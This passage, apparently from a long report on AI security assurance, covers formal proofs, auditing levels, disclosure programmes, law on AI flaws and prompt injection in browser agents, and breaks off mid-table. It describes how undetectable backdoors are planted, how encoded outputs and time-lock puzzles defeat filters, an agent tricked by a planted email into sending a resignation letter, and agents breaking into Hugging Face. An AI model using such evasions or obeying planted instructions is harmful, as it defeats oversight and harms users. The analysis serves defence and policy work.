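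Mathematical proof is best suited to the conventional parts of an AI system. Engineers can verify cryptographic code that protects stored weights, rules that decide which accounts may use which tools, and a kernel that confines an AI agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment for running its code. These verified parts limit the damage a jailbroken model can do. Proof would also suit a rule such as "every request passes through the classifier and the log". Trying to prove this for Anthropic's systems might have exposed the flag that switched off both for contractors, if the formal description of those systems had included the contractor platforms. Such a proof would not show that the classifier recognises dangerous requests.

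Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks too. A typical proof shows that no change below a certain size to a particular image will alter the label the network gives it. Such proofs have mostly covered networks far smaller than a modern language model, and each applies only to inputs close to one example. A jailbreak can be any text, so checking the inputs close to one example would not rule out jailbreaks.

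AI may make proofs less work to write. Zhang and colleagues trained a fairly small language model, with about seven billion parameters, to write proofs for seL4. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems. The previous best was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems. On three other security-related projects, the model proved 53.88% of 451 theorems. The proof checker rejects faulty proofs, so nobody has to trust the model.

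Larger models would probably do better. However, people had already written the theorems, and the researchers gave the model the relevant definitions and previously proved results. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can write proofs, which is the laborious part of verification, but not whether it can choose what to prove. Even a perfect proof-writing model would not have added timing to seL4's specification unless somebody had asked for it.

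### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Researchers have proved some limits on what any test or filter can achieve. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that hires an untrustworthy firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

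If secure digital signatures exist, the firm can do this to any classifier so that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs will find even one case where it differs from the honest version. A stronger result applies to a bank that can inspect the weights and training data. The firm follows the normal training procedure but tampers with the random numbers it uses, and no efficient method can tell the resulting classifier from an honest one. The proof of this result assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, and it covers only two simple kinds of network.

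Neither theorem shows that any deployed model has a backdoor, or that a backdoor in a large language model could go undetected by someone who can inspect the weights. Both assume that the trainer is malicious. An honest developer is more likely to worry about outsiders who slip poisoned examples into its training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that such outsiders can't make a backdoor as hard to detect as a malicious trainer can.

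If an attacker can use poisoned examples to teach a model to recognise a hidden trigger, a defender with the same number of examples, each marked as a trigger or not, could repeat the training and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko's experiments on four language models, with seven to nine billion parameters each, fit this argument. But the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, and a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor has none, so the theorem doesn't show how to discover that a trigger exists.

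Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead of the finished model. The trainer could prove that it ran an agreed procedure with properly random numbers. Training with such a proof would cost considerably more than training alone, and the approach is much harder to apply when the customer also relies on the trainer to choose the procedure.

### Filters that cannot catch everything

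Classifiers are meant to block text according to its meaning. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two arguments that this cannot work perfectly. One uses Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, so a filter cannot identify every program that would do something forbidden. The researchers concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length.

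Their other argument does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a model can rewrite its answers in any reversible code, and the filter doesn't know which codes the user can read. Any harmless-looking answer could then be a coded version of a forbidden one, so a filter that must block every forbidden answer, however encoded, has to block everything.

A useful filter may fall short of this very demanding standard. The argument also assumes that the model encodes its answers reliably, which the researchers say existing models might not do. It applies only to output filters, so it doesn't rule out blocking the request in which a user explains the code.

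*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) also considers filters on requests. It uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a known minimum time to solve. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't detect a harmful request hidden inside it, while a slower, more powerful model can solve the puzzle and follow the request. If such puzzles exist, some models can't be protected by any filter that runs much faster than they do.

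Commercial classifiers are usually smaller than the models they guard, so the assumption about speed is realistic. The model in the theorem is less realistic, since Ball and colleagues constructed it for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be "contrived". They have not shown that Claude or GPT would solve such a puzzle and follow the instructions inside. Their theorem on outputs holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but its proof uses a constructed standard of harm as well as a constructed model.

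Their theorems show only that external filters fail for some models, which is weaker than their conclusion that no external filter can make a model safe. A developer can't use a filter's general design as proof that it will stop every attack on every model. Critics also can't use these theorems to estimate how long a particular product would withstand an expert. UK AISI's timed attacks are better evidence for that.

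### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to make proof central to AI safety despite these difficulties. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk systems provide a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee would need a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

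They argue that society already expects this kind of evidence for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Testing alone has a poor record by comparison. OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

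The obvious difficulty is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. It can also include the chance of error. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, an AI that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

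(1 − ε)^n

With an error rate of one in 1,000 per step, this guarantees about a 90% chance of staying safe over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The actual chance may be much higher, but an AI agent that works for days would need an extremely accurate world model for the guarantee to be useful.

The main problem is specifying "harmful", and a better world model would not solve it. Engineers can specify that a drone must stay within a certain area or that a proposed drug molecule must not exceed a certain toxicity. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that it is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. Requiring the AI never to give advice it believes is harmful doesn't help much, because nobody has a reliable way to extract a model's beliefs.

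They suggest using several specifications at once, or writing the specification in formal logic and letting neural networks represent human concepts that are hard to define. But if a neural network decides what counts as harm, an attacker can look for cases it misjudges, as attackers already do with classifiers. The AI could then give dangerous advice without violating its specification, and the proof would still be valid.

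## Checking the claim from outside

The developer holds nearly all the evidence for a security claim, including the test logs, severity ratings, record of fixes and any proofs. A customer or official who wants to check the claim has to rely on what the developer publishes, unless the developer or a law gives someone independent access to the rest.

### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders often can't tell whether the system on sale is the one the testers attacked. They can send prompts to the public product, but they can't see whether its classifiers and standing instructions match those in the tests. They also see only the findings the developer chose to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

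Severity ratings are hard to check too, and even experts can get them wrong. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities that CAISI's testers found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to attackers. After further analysis, they combined the two into an attack that worked about half the time and could take control of the computer the agent was using. If they had kept their first judgement, someone reading a summary of the results would have had no way to challenge it.

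Outsiders also cannot easily confirm a fix, because retesting requires details of the attack. Even invited reviewers may not confirm one. Soni and Mehraj reported for Reuters in October 2026 that OpenAI told the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research it had fixed all the flaws they found in its production safeguards, but the nonprofits had not verified this. OpenAI could also redact sensitive information from their findings, and they could not independently disclose what it had removed.

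### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this information. Attackers can use a detailed account of an unfixed flaw to exploit it, and a jailbreak report may include the dangerous answers the jailbreak produced. Thieves, competitors and foreign governments would want model weights and security plans. According to Soni and Mehraj, AI companies also worry that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law limits access to some data and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain material.

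These are reasons to keep information from the public, but companies in other industries routinely show confidential records to financial auditors and potential buyers. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI. Auditors could work at the company's offices on monitored computers, or the company could show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has software meant to let an outsider test a model without either side revealing confidential information to the other. It has tried the software with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

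If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Customers could reason similarly. The risk of helping attackers explains why a developer won't describe an open flaw, but it is a much weaker excuse for not saying how many serious flaws are open and for how long.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

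The phrase "independently tested" could describe a few weeks of prompting or years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through a programmers' interface, with classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | The company's statements, mostly at face value | No obvious problem appeared in this system in the time available |
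| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to the workings of several systems; samples of logs; internal safety documents and decision records; staff interviews | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules in the cases examined |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, training data and relevant staff; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no large undisclosed training runs, and most concealment would have come to light |
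| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Well-studied cryptography is sound, and nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | The company kept to the agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat |

An AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks, and Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate its cost at $300,000 to $600,000. AAL-2 takes months and might cost $1 million or more. At this level, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They also verify most or all of the company's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. AAL-3 and AAL-4 need continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year.

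In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year if companies invested in it, and recommended it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the time, they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might be ready in 2027 with enough investment. They called these dates uncertain. One obstacle is that auditors can't be confident a company has no hidden models without a reliable account of how it uses all its computing power.

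Anthropic's contractor gap shows how the levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor testing the public version of Claude would have found the biological-weapons classifiers running and had no reason to ask about contractors. An AAL-2 auditor would have found the gap only if they happened to sample the contractor platforms. An AAL-3 auditor would have had the authority to examine every platform and should have found the gap, provided the monitoring covered them all.

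A good audit can establish that the developer carried out the search it described, reported the results fairly and released the version it tested. But a high assurance level does not mean that the system is secure. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer has left a serious flaw unfixed, and auditors at any level can miss zero-days.

Some of the proposal's contributors also have an interest in its adoption. They work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI companies and would probably get more work if audits became standard. This is no reason to reject the levels, since the proposal openly describes what each kind of audit would miss, but developers and customers may judge the costs differently than the contributors do.

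### Who pays, who chooses and who redacts

An auditor with excellent access may still be lenient with a company that could hire someone else next year. Brundage and colleagues say payment must not depend on the result, but they consider this insufficient because the auditor may still hope for more work or continued access. They note that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit.

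Other professions also limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. Such a limit would be hard to apply to AI audits because there are so few leading developers. Experts are also scarce, and many own shares in the companies they would examine, which creates another conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit and require other team members to disclose theirs. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the US board that has overseen the auditors of public companies since the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere.

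State of AI's *Your AI Vendor Is Issuing Its Own SOC 2* (2026), an article for business buyers, compares OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra with SOC 2, a common type of audit report on a supplier's security controls. OpenAI wrote the framework, set the threshold and ran the evaluation. In a SOC 2 audit, a professional body writes the criteria, a licensed accounting firm applies them and other accountants review the firm's work. The supplier normally pays for a SOC 2 audit too, so a report can still have value when the audited company pays for it, if outsiders control the criteria and supervise the auditor.

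How much outside evaluators can check depends on the terms of their access, as OpenAI's latest programme shows. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

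Critics replied that this was far less than employees get. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team and can choose which employees the team speaks to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but other coverage supports much of the criticism. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says no assessor can read the company's internal messages and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

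In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the terms under which Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These protections are reasonable because readers will at least know where evidence is missing.

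The assessments' scope limits their value more than the redactions do. They mostly examine whether OpenAI's models misbehave and whether the company would notice. According to thezvi, none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which thezvi thinks makes its role look a lot like contract work. Even if all four assessors report good results, a customer will learn little about prompt injection or jailbreaks by outsiders.

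A lack of time can limit an outside check as seriously as a lack of access. According to Mother Jones, outside researchers had six days on site to investigate OpenAI after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

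METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, offers a simple way to handle redactions. It states at the top that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. Readers still have to trust METR, but they don't have to guess whether a company removed decisive evidence.

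### Bounties and disclosure programmes

Auditors need an invitation or a legal right of access, but any user may find a flaw. Bug bounties and disclosure programmes are a useful check on a developer's claim only if users can take part and the results eventually become public.

AI Frontiers reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks, which researchers must be accepted to join. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company grades their reports against criteria they can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid them to discuss even resolved flaws outside the programme without the company's consent. It is unclear whether they may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

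A temporary ban on publication protects the public while the developer works on a repair, but a permanent one also protects the developer's reputation. Under a permanent ban, the absence of published jailbreaks is very weak evidence of security, because the people most likely to have found one may have agreed never to mention it. AI Frontiers proposes letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set waiting period, and tell governments and other affected developers sooner.

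Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) accept reports of conventional flaws, such as a way into other users' accounts, but no reports of jailbreaks. Google argues that addressing jailbreaks takes long-term work by several kinds of specialist, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. It relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. In the article's test of these buttons, there was no way to describe a jailbreak method. Google may be right that jailbreaks are hard to fix, but it could still accept reports of them.

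Rich Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. If a company never assesses such a report, the jailbreak may never appear on its list of known flaws. The company could then announce that it knows of no critical vulnerabilities, although someone had told it about one. Legal scholars cited in an article Barton-Cooper co-wrote warn that fear of lawsuits may encourage companies to leave reports unassessed, because a written record of a risk could later help prove negligence.

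Researchers take legal risks as well. Testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use. Some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for security flaws in good faith, but it may not cover jailbreaks. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for researchers and auditors who follow established good practice.

An AI Frontiers article proposes an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer and publish statistics on how long repairs take. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role for ordinary software since 1988, and in July 2026 researchers at several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends the center reports about AI systems. Developers can still ignore the reports. Adam Gleave, the article's co-author, runs FAR.AI, which tests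 models for several developers. He writes that companies dispute even FAR.AI's severity ratings and don't guarantee to act on its findings.

### What the law requires

Until 2026, no US state required outside audits of leading AI developers. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the US law firm Cooley, explains that California and New York made these companies publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but did not require independent checks of their compliance. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law that will require annual outside audits, starting in 2028, of any developer that trains models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million.

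The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following its own published framework. The Act does not require the auditor to attack the model, so a developer that followed its framework's procedures could pass the audit even if its system has a critical vulnerability.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one the governor signed, lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. It bars each from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payments that depend on the result. The auditor gets all material reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer may require the auditor to read it on site and may restrict note-taking. The lead auditor must sign the report. The developer may redact the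 published version to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

Officials may not see the full audit reports. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive them in full, but the engrossed text of the bill gives them redacted versions. If the signed Act kept that wording, the developer would decide, within the permitted grounds for redaction, what the officials could read.

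California has since created a voluntary system. According to Senator McNerney's office, SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI models under a state agency's supervision. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The two laws may make it easier to find a credible auditor, but SB 813 doesn't require developers to use one.

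The federal government has relied on companies' commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. OpenAI says it agreed in the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, and it presents its November programme as part of that commitment. NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (September 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company would not be breaking the law by giving its assessors very little access.

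Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attack, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure from intruders. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, in some circumstances, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

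The Commission can fine a company for giving it misleading information, up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that told the Commission its testers had found no critical vulnerabilities, while holding reports of several, would risk such a fine. The Act also sets security requirements for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as recruitment, but those do not yet apply. A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers how manufacturers handle vulnerabilities in digital products.

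### The cost of a false statement

From January 2027, Illinois will also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not misrepresent how they follow their safety frameworks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The engrossed text exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A false claim that an email assistant resists prompt injection would probably fall outside it.

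Older laws against deceptive business practices cover more kinds of statements. California used one on 16 November 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also accuses it of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

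According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, as well as any profits from the alleged misconduct. The total penalty would depend heavily on what the court counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, or $2.5 billion if it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million customers. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

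The best-known US case about a company's security claims ended without a ruling on whether they were fraudulent. SolarWinds sold network-management software that hackers had altered to get into its customers' systems. In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued the company and its head of security for misleading investors. A federal judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but let the SEC pursue its fraud claim over a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described its password rules and access controls. The SEC alleged that staff knew the real practices were much worse. The SEC dropped the case permanently in November 2025. SolarWinds had already agreed to pay $26 million to settle a related shareholder suit.

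The judge had also dismissed claims based on press releases and blog posts, because their praise of the company's security was too general for investors to rely on. This gives developers an incentive to be vague, because a precise statement about which safeguards are in place is easier to sue over than a general assurance that security is excellent.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, can act without showing that investors lost money. In January 2025, it accused the web-hosting company GoDaddy of misleading customers about its security and neglecting basic precautions. The FTC said this neglect had led to several breaches. GoDaddy settled, and the FTC finalised the settlement order in May. The order imposed no fine, but it required GoDaddy to set up a proper security programme, stop misrepresenting its security and hire an independent assessor to review the programme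 every two years.

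## Known issues left for a later version

A deferred issue is a known vulnerability that a developer leaves unfixed at release and assigns to a later version. Until the fix arrives, users carry some residual risk, meaning the risk that remains despite the developer's existing safeguards and fixes. Deferral can be sensible, but a developer can also use it to avoid ever fixing the flaw. Developers can avoid misleading customers by publishing the flaws that remain in a product and saying when the fixes are due.

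### The case for waiting

Engineers usually know of more flaws than they can fix before a release, and a company that waited to fix them all might never release anything. Most of those flaws will never hurt anyone. In 2021, CISA estimated that attackers had used fewer than 4% of known software vulnerabilities. A team that fixed flaws in the order it found them would therefore spend most of its time on flaws that attackers don't use.

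Rushed changes can also do damage. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update reached customers very quickly, as urgent repairs do, although it was not a repair for a vulnerability.

A repair to an AI system can block harmless use, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did. Retraining the model is riskier, because it can change behaviour unrelated to the flaw. Customers then have to check that their products still work. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page advises them to start testing replacements well before the old model is retired.

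Withdrawing the product until the repair is ready also has a downside, as Anthropic argued when it suspended Fable 5. That argument is reasonable if a jailbreak gives attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but it would be much weaker for a flaw that exposed users' email.

All this supports fixing the most dangerous flaws first and testing the repairs properly, but not hiding the remaining flaws or failing to set dates for fixing them.

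### "Known exploitable vulnerabilities" in EU law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act appears to forbid deferring fixes for known vulnerabilities. *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* requires products with digital elements to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), most of the Act's obligations, including this one, apply from 11 December 2027.

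The words "known" and "exploitable" both narrow the rule. The Act calls a vulnerability exploitable if an attacker could effectively use it under practical operating conditions, so a flaw that works only in a laboratory may not count. Sorena, a compliance vendor, notes that the European Commission's published answers on the Act call for a case-by-case assessment that includes protections already in place. If the email assistant sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a message, but the mail software sends only what the user has approved, the manufacturer could argue that the flaw is not exploitable for stealing mail.

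Whether a vulnerability counts as "known" is partly outside the manufacturer's control. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) says that a vulnerability may be known once reliable media have reported it prominently. In that case, a company could not claim ignorance on the grounds that nobody had read its security inbox. But a press report does not establish whether the flaw affects a particular product, and the draft allows a limited time to investigate.

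The draft also treats the whole requirement as "a risk-based obligation". If someone finds a flaw shortly before launch, the manufacturer decides whether the product can still go on sale securely, taking into account the flaw's severity, exploitability and likely effects. This gives manufacturers more room to defer fixes than the wording of the law suggests.

The Commission adopted the final guidance on 27 July 2026. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, lists five changes it sought and obtained, none of which concerns this rule. The guidance does not bind companies or courts, although national authorities will probably follow it.

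Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, under the guidance, a manufacturer may not judge residual risk by its own risk tolerance, its commercial strategy or the cost of a repair. It has to meet the Act's security requirements. If the available protections are not enough, it may have to change the product's design, remove a function or restrict the intended use.

After a product goes on sale, the manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities "without delay" and provide free security updates, separately from new features where technically feasible. The common promise to fix a flaw in the next version conflicts with these requirements. For an AI system, a new classifier can be a separate security update, but a retrained model usually combines the repair with many other changes.

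Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). A final report is due within 14 days of a fix. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, says these reporting duties cover products sold before December 2027 and continue after the manufacturer's support ends. The duties do not cover a deferred flaw that nobody has exploited.

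### Which AI products the Act covers

Many AI services, probably including website chatbots, fall outside the Act. Orrick explains that it covers software that users download, install or otherwise receive to run themselves, but generally not software that they access on the supplier's computers.

An installed app is different, because the Act also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs for one of its functions. If an AI company sells a desktop assistant that depends on the company's own model, the servers running that model are probably covered too. The same model could therefore be subject to the Act when someone uses it through the app but exempt when they use it through a website.

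The Act lists web browsers as "important products", which face stricter assessment. This makes the Act especially relevant to browsers with built-in AI agents.

If a model's published weights qualify as free and open-source software and the developer earns nothing from them, the developer may not have placed them on the market in the Act's sense. A company that builds them into a paid product would still be responsible for that product. The Commission has said it may issue further guidance on how the Act fits with the AI Act, so some of the limits on what the Act covers could change.

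### American deadlines

US federal rules more openly accept that some flaws will be left for later, but they require deadlines for fixing them. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, has long required providers to keep a "plan of action and milestones" that lists each open flaw with a responsible person, the planned steps and a completion date.

FedRAMP has traditionally given providers 30 days to fix high-risk flaws, 90 days for moderate ones and 180 days for low ones. A provider can request an exception if the fix would stop the service from working, but under the traditional rules it could get one for a high-risk flaw only if it first reduced the risk by other means. FedRAMP has since begun moving towards limits that also depend on whether attackers can reach and exploit the flaw.

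The traditional rules cover flaws that a provider must wait for another company to fix, a common situation in AI. The provider has to check on progress at least monthly and keep the flaw on its own list. A firm that builds an assistant on someone else's model could do the same for flaws in the model, since it cannot retrain the model itself.

CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The November 2021 directive that created it normally gave federal agencies two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw, whatever its severity score. Evidence of real attacks is still a major factor in CISA's newer decision framework.

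A jailbreak would rarely qualify for CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which lists only flaws with an identification number in the public CVE register, a clear remedy and reliable evidence of exploitation. Jailbreaks seldom get CVE numbers, and the customer usually has no patch to install. A developer could still apply the catalogue's principle and reconsider any decision to delay a fix as soon as attackers start using the flaw.

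### Developers' own standards

AI developers' safety frameworks also accept residual risk, but leave most of the judgement to the developer. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a highly capable model. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards meet this standard, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The framework sets no repair deadlines for individual flaws.

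This flexibility is understandable, since nobody can reduce the risk of misuse to zero and a fixed number would be hard to defend. However, a company needs good information to make this decision. Anthropic, for example, didn't know about the gap with its contractors, so it couldn't have knowingly accepted the risk from it.

### Prompt injection in browser agents

In October 2025, OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with an AI agent that can act on the user's accounts. The agent reads web pages and messages written by strangers, so it is exposed to prompt injection. OpenAI's head of security acknowledged the week of the launch that the problem was unsolved. In December, the company wrote that prompt injection, like scams and other online deception, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

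OpenAI also described a demonstration in which its own automated attacker succeeded. A user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation instead. After an update, the agent detected the planted instructions and warned the user.

The UK's NCSC explained that month why a complete fix may be impossible. In an older kind of attack, outsiders slip commands into the data that a website passes to its database. Programmers can stop this by keeping commands and data separate. A language model has no internal boundary between the two, because it receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text. The NCSC therefore advised designers to assume that the model can be fooled and to limit what it can do.

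The Decoder's *Anthropics Claude Sonnet 4.6 arrives with smarter search and coding skills* reports that Sonnet 4.6 resisted attacks significantly better than Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic released the model in February 2026 and made it the default for free and Pro users. The company also disclosed that, when operating a computer's graphical interface, the model completed simple spreadsheet tasks clearly linked to crime, although it refused the same tasks in other settings. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved the same way.

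Publishing the weakness let customers decide whether to use the feature. They could also avoid AI browsers altogether, and in December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block them for the time being.

Developers can defer the repair of a particular prompt injection weakness, but calling prompt injection in general a deferred issue would be misleading because it has no known cure. They have to treat it as a lasting risk and design around it, for example by requiring a person's approval before the agent sends a message or spends money. Approval has limits, since people who see dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

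From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act may require the maker of an AI browser to show that the browser's remaining risk is low enough, even though the underlying flaw is well known. A maker that cannot show this may have to remove some of the agent's abilities.

### Old models that stay on sale

Fixing a problem in a new model doesn't help customers who still use the old one. *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?*, Scott's brief for product managers, describes such a case from August 2026. Anthropic's rules forbid explicit sexual content, but Claude Opus 4.6 produced it in response to all ten direct requests in a test. A researcher got more explicit material through a longer conversation, reported the problem through Anthropic's bug bounty and received only automated replies.

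Ten requests are a small sample, but if they were independent, ten successes put the 95% lower limit on the success rate at about 74%. Scott's account is second-hand, and the content is far less dangerous than help with a weapon. Anthropic may have meant the model to refuse these requests, or it may only have meant to forbid customers from making them. If it only meant to forbid them, no safeguard in the model was defeated, although the result would be almost the same for a customer who relied on the rule.

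Scott writes that Opus 4.6 still handled about 1.17 million requests on one day in August, and suggests that newer versions had fixed the flaw. In late November, Anthropic still classed the model as "active", which it defines as fully supported and recommended for use, and it does not plan to retire the model before 5 February 2027. The automated replies do not show whether someone at the company examined the report and chose to accept the flaw, or nobody looked at it.

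0DIN's tests give a broader picture. The company runs its catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, gives the number that worked on three Claude models:

| Model | Known jailbreaks that worked | Status in late November 2026 | Earliest retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
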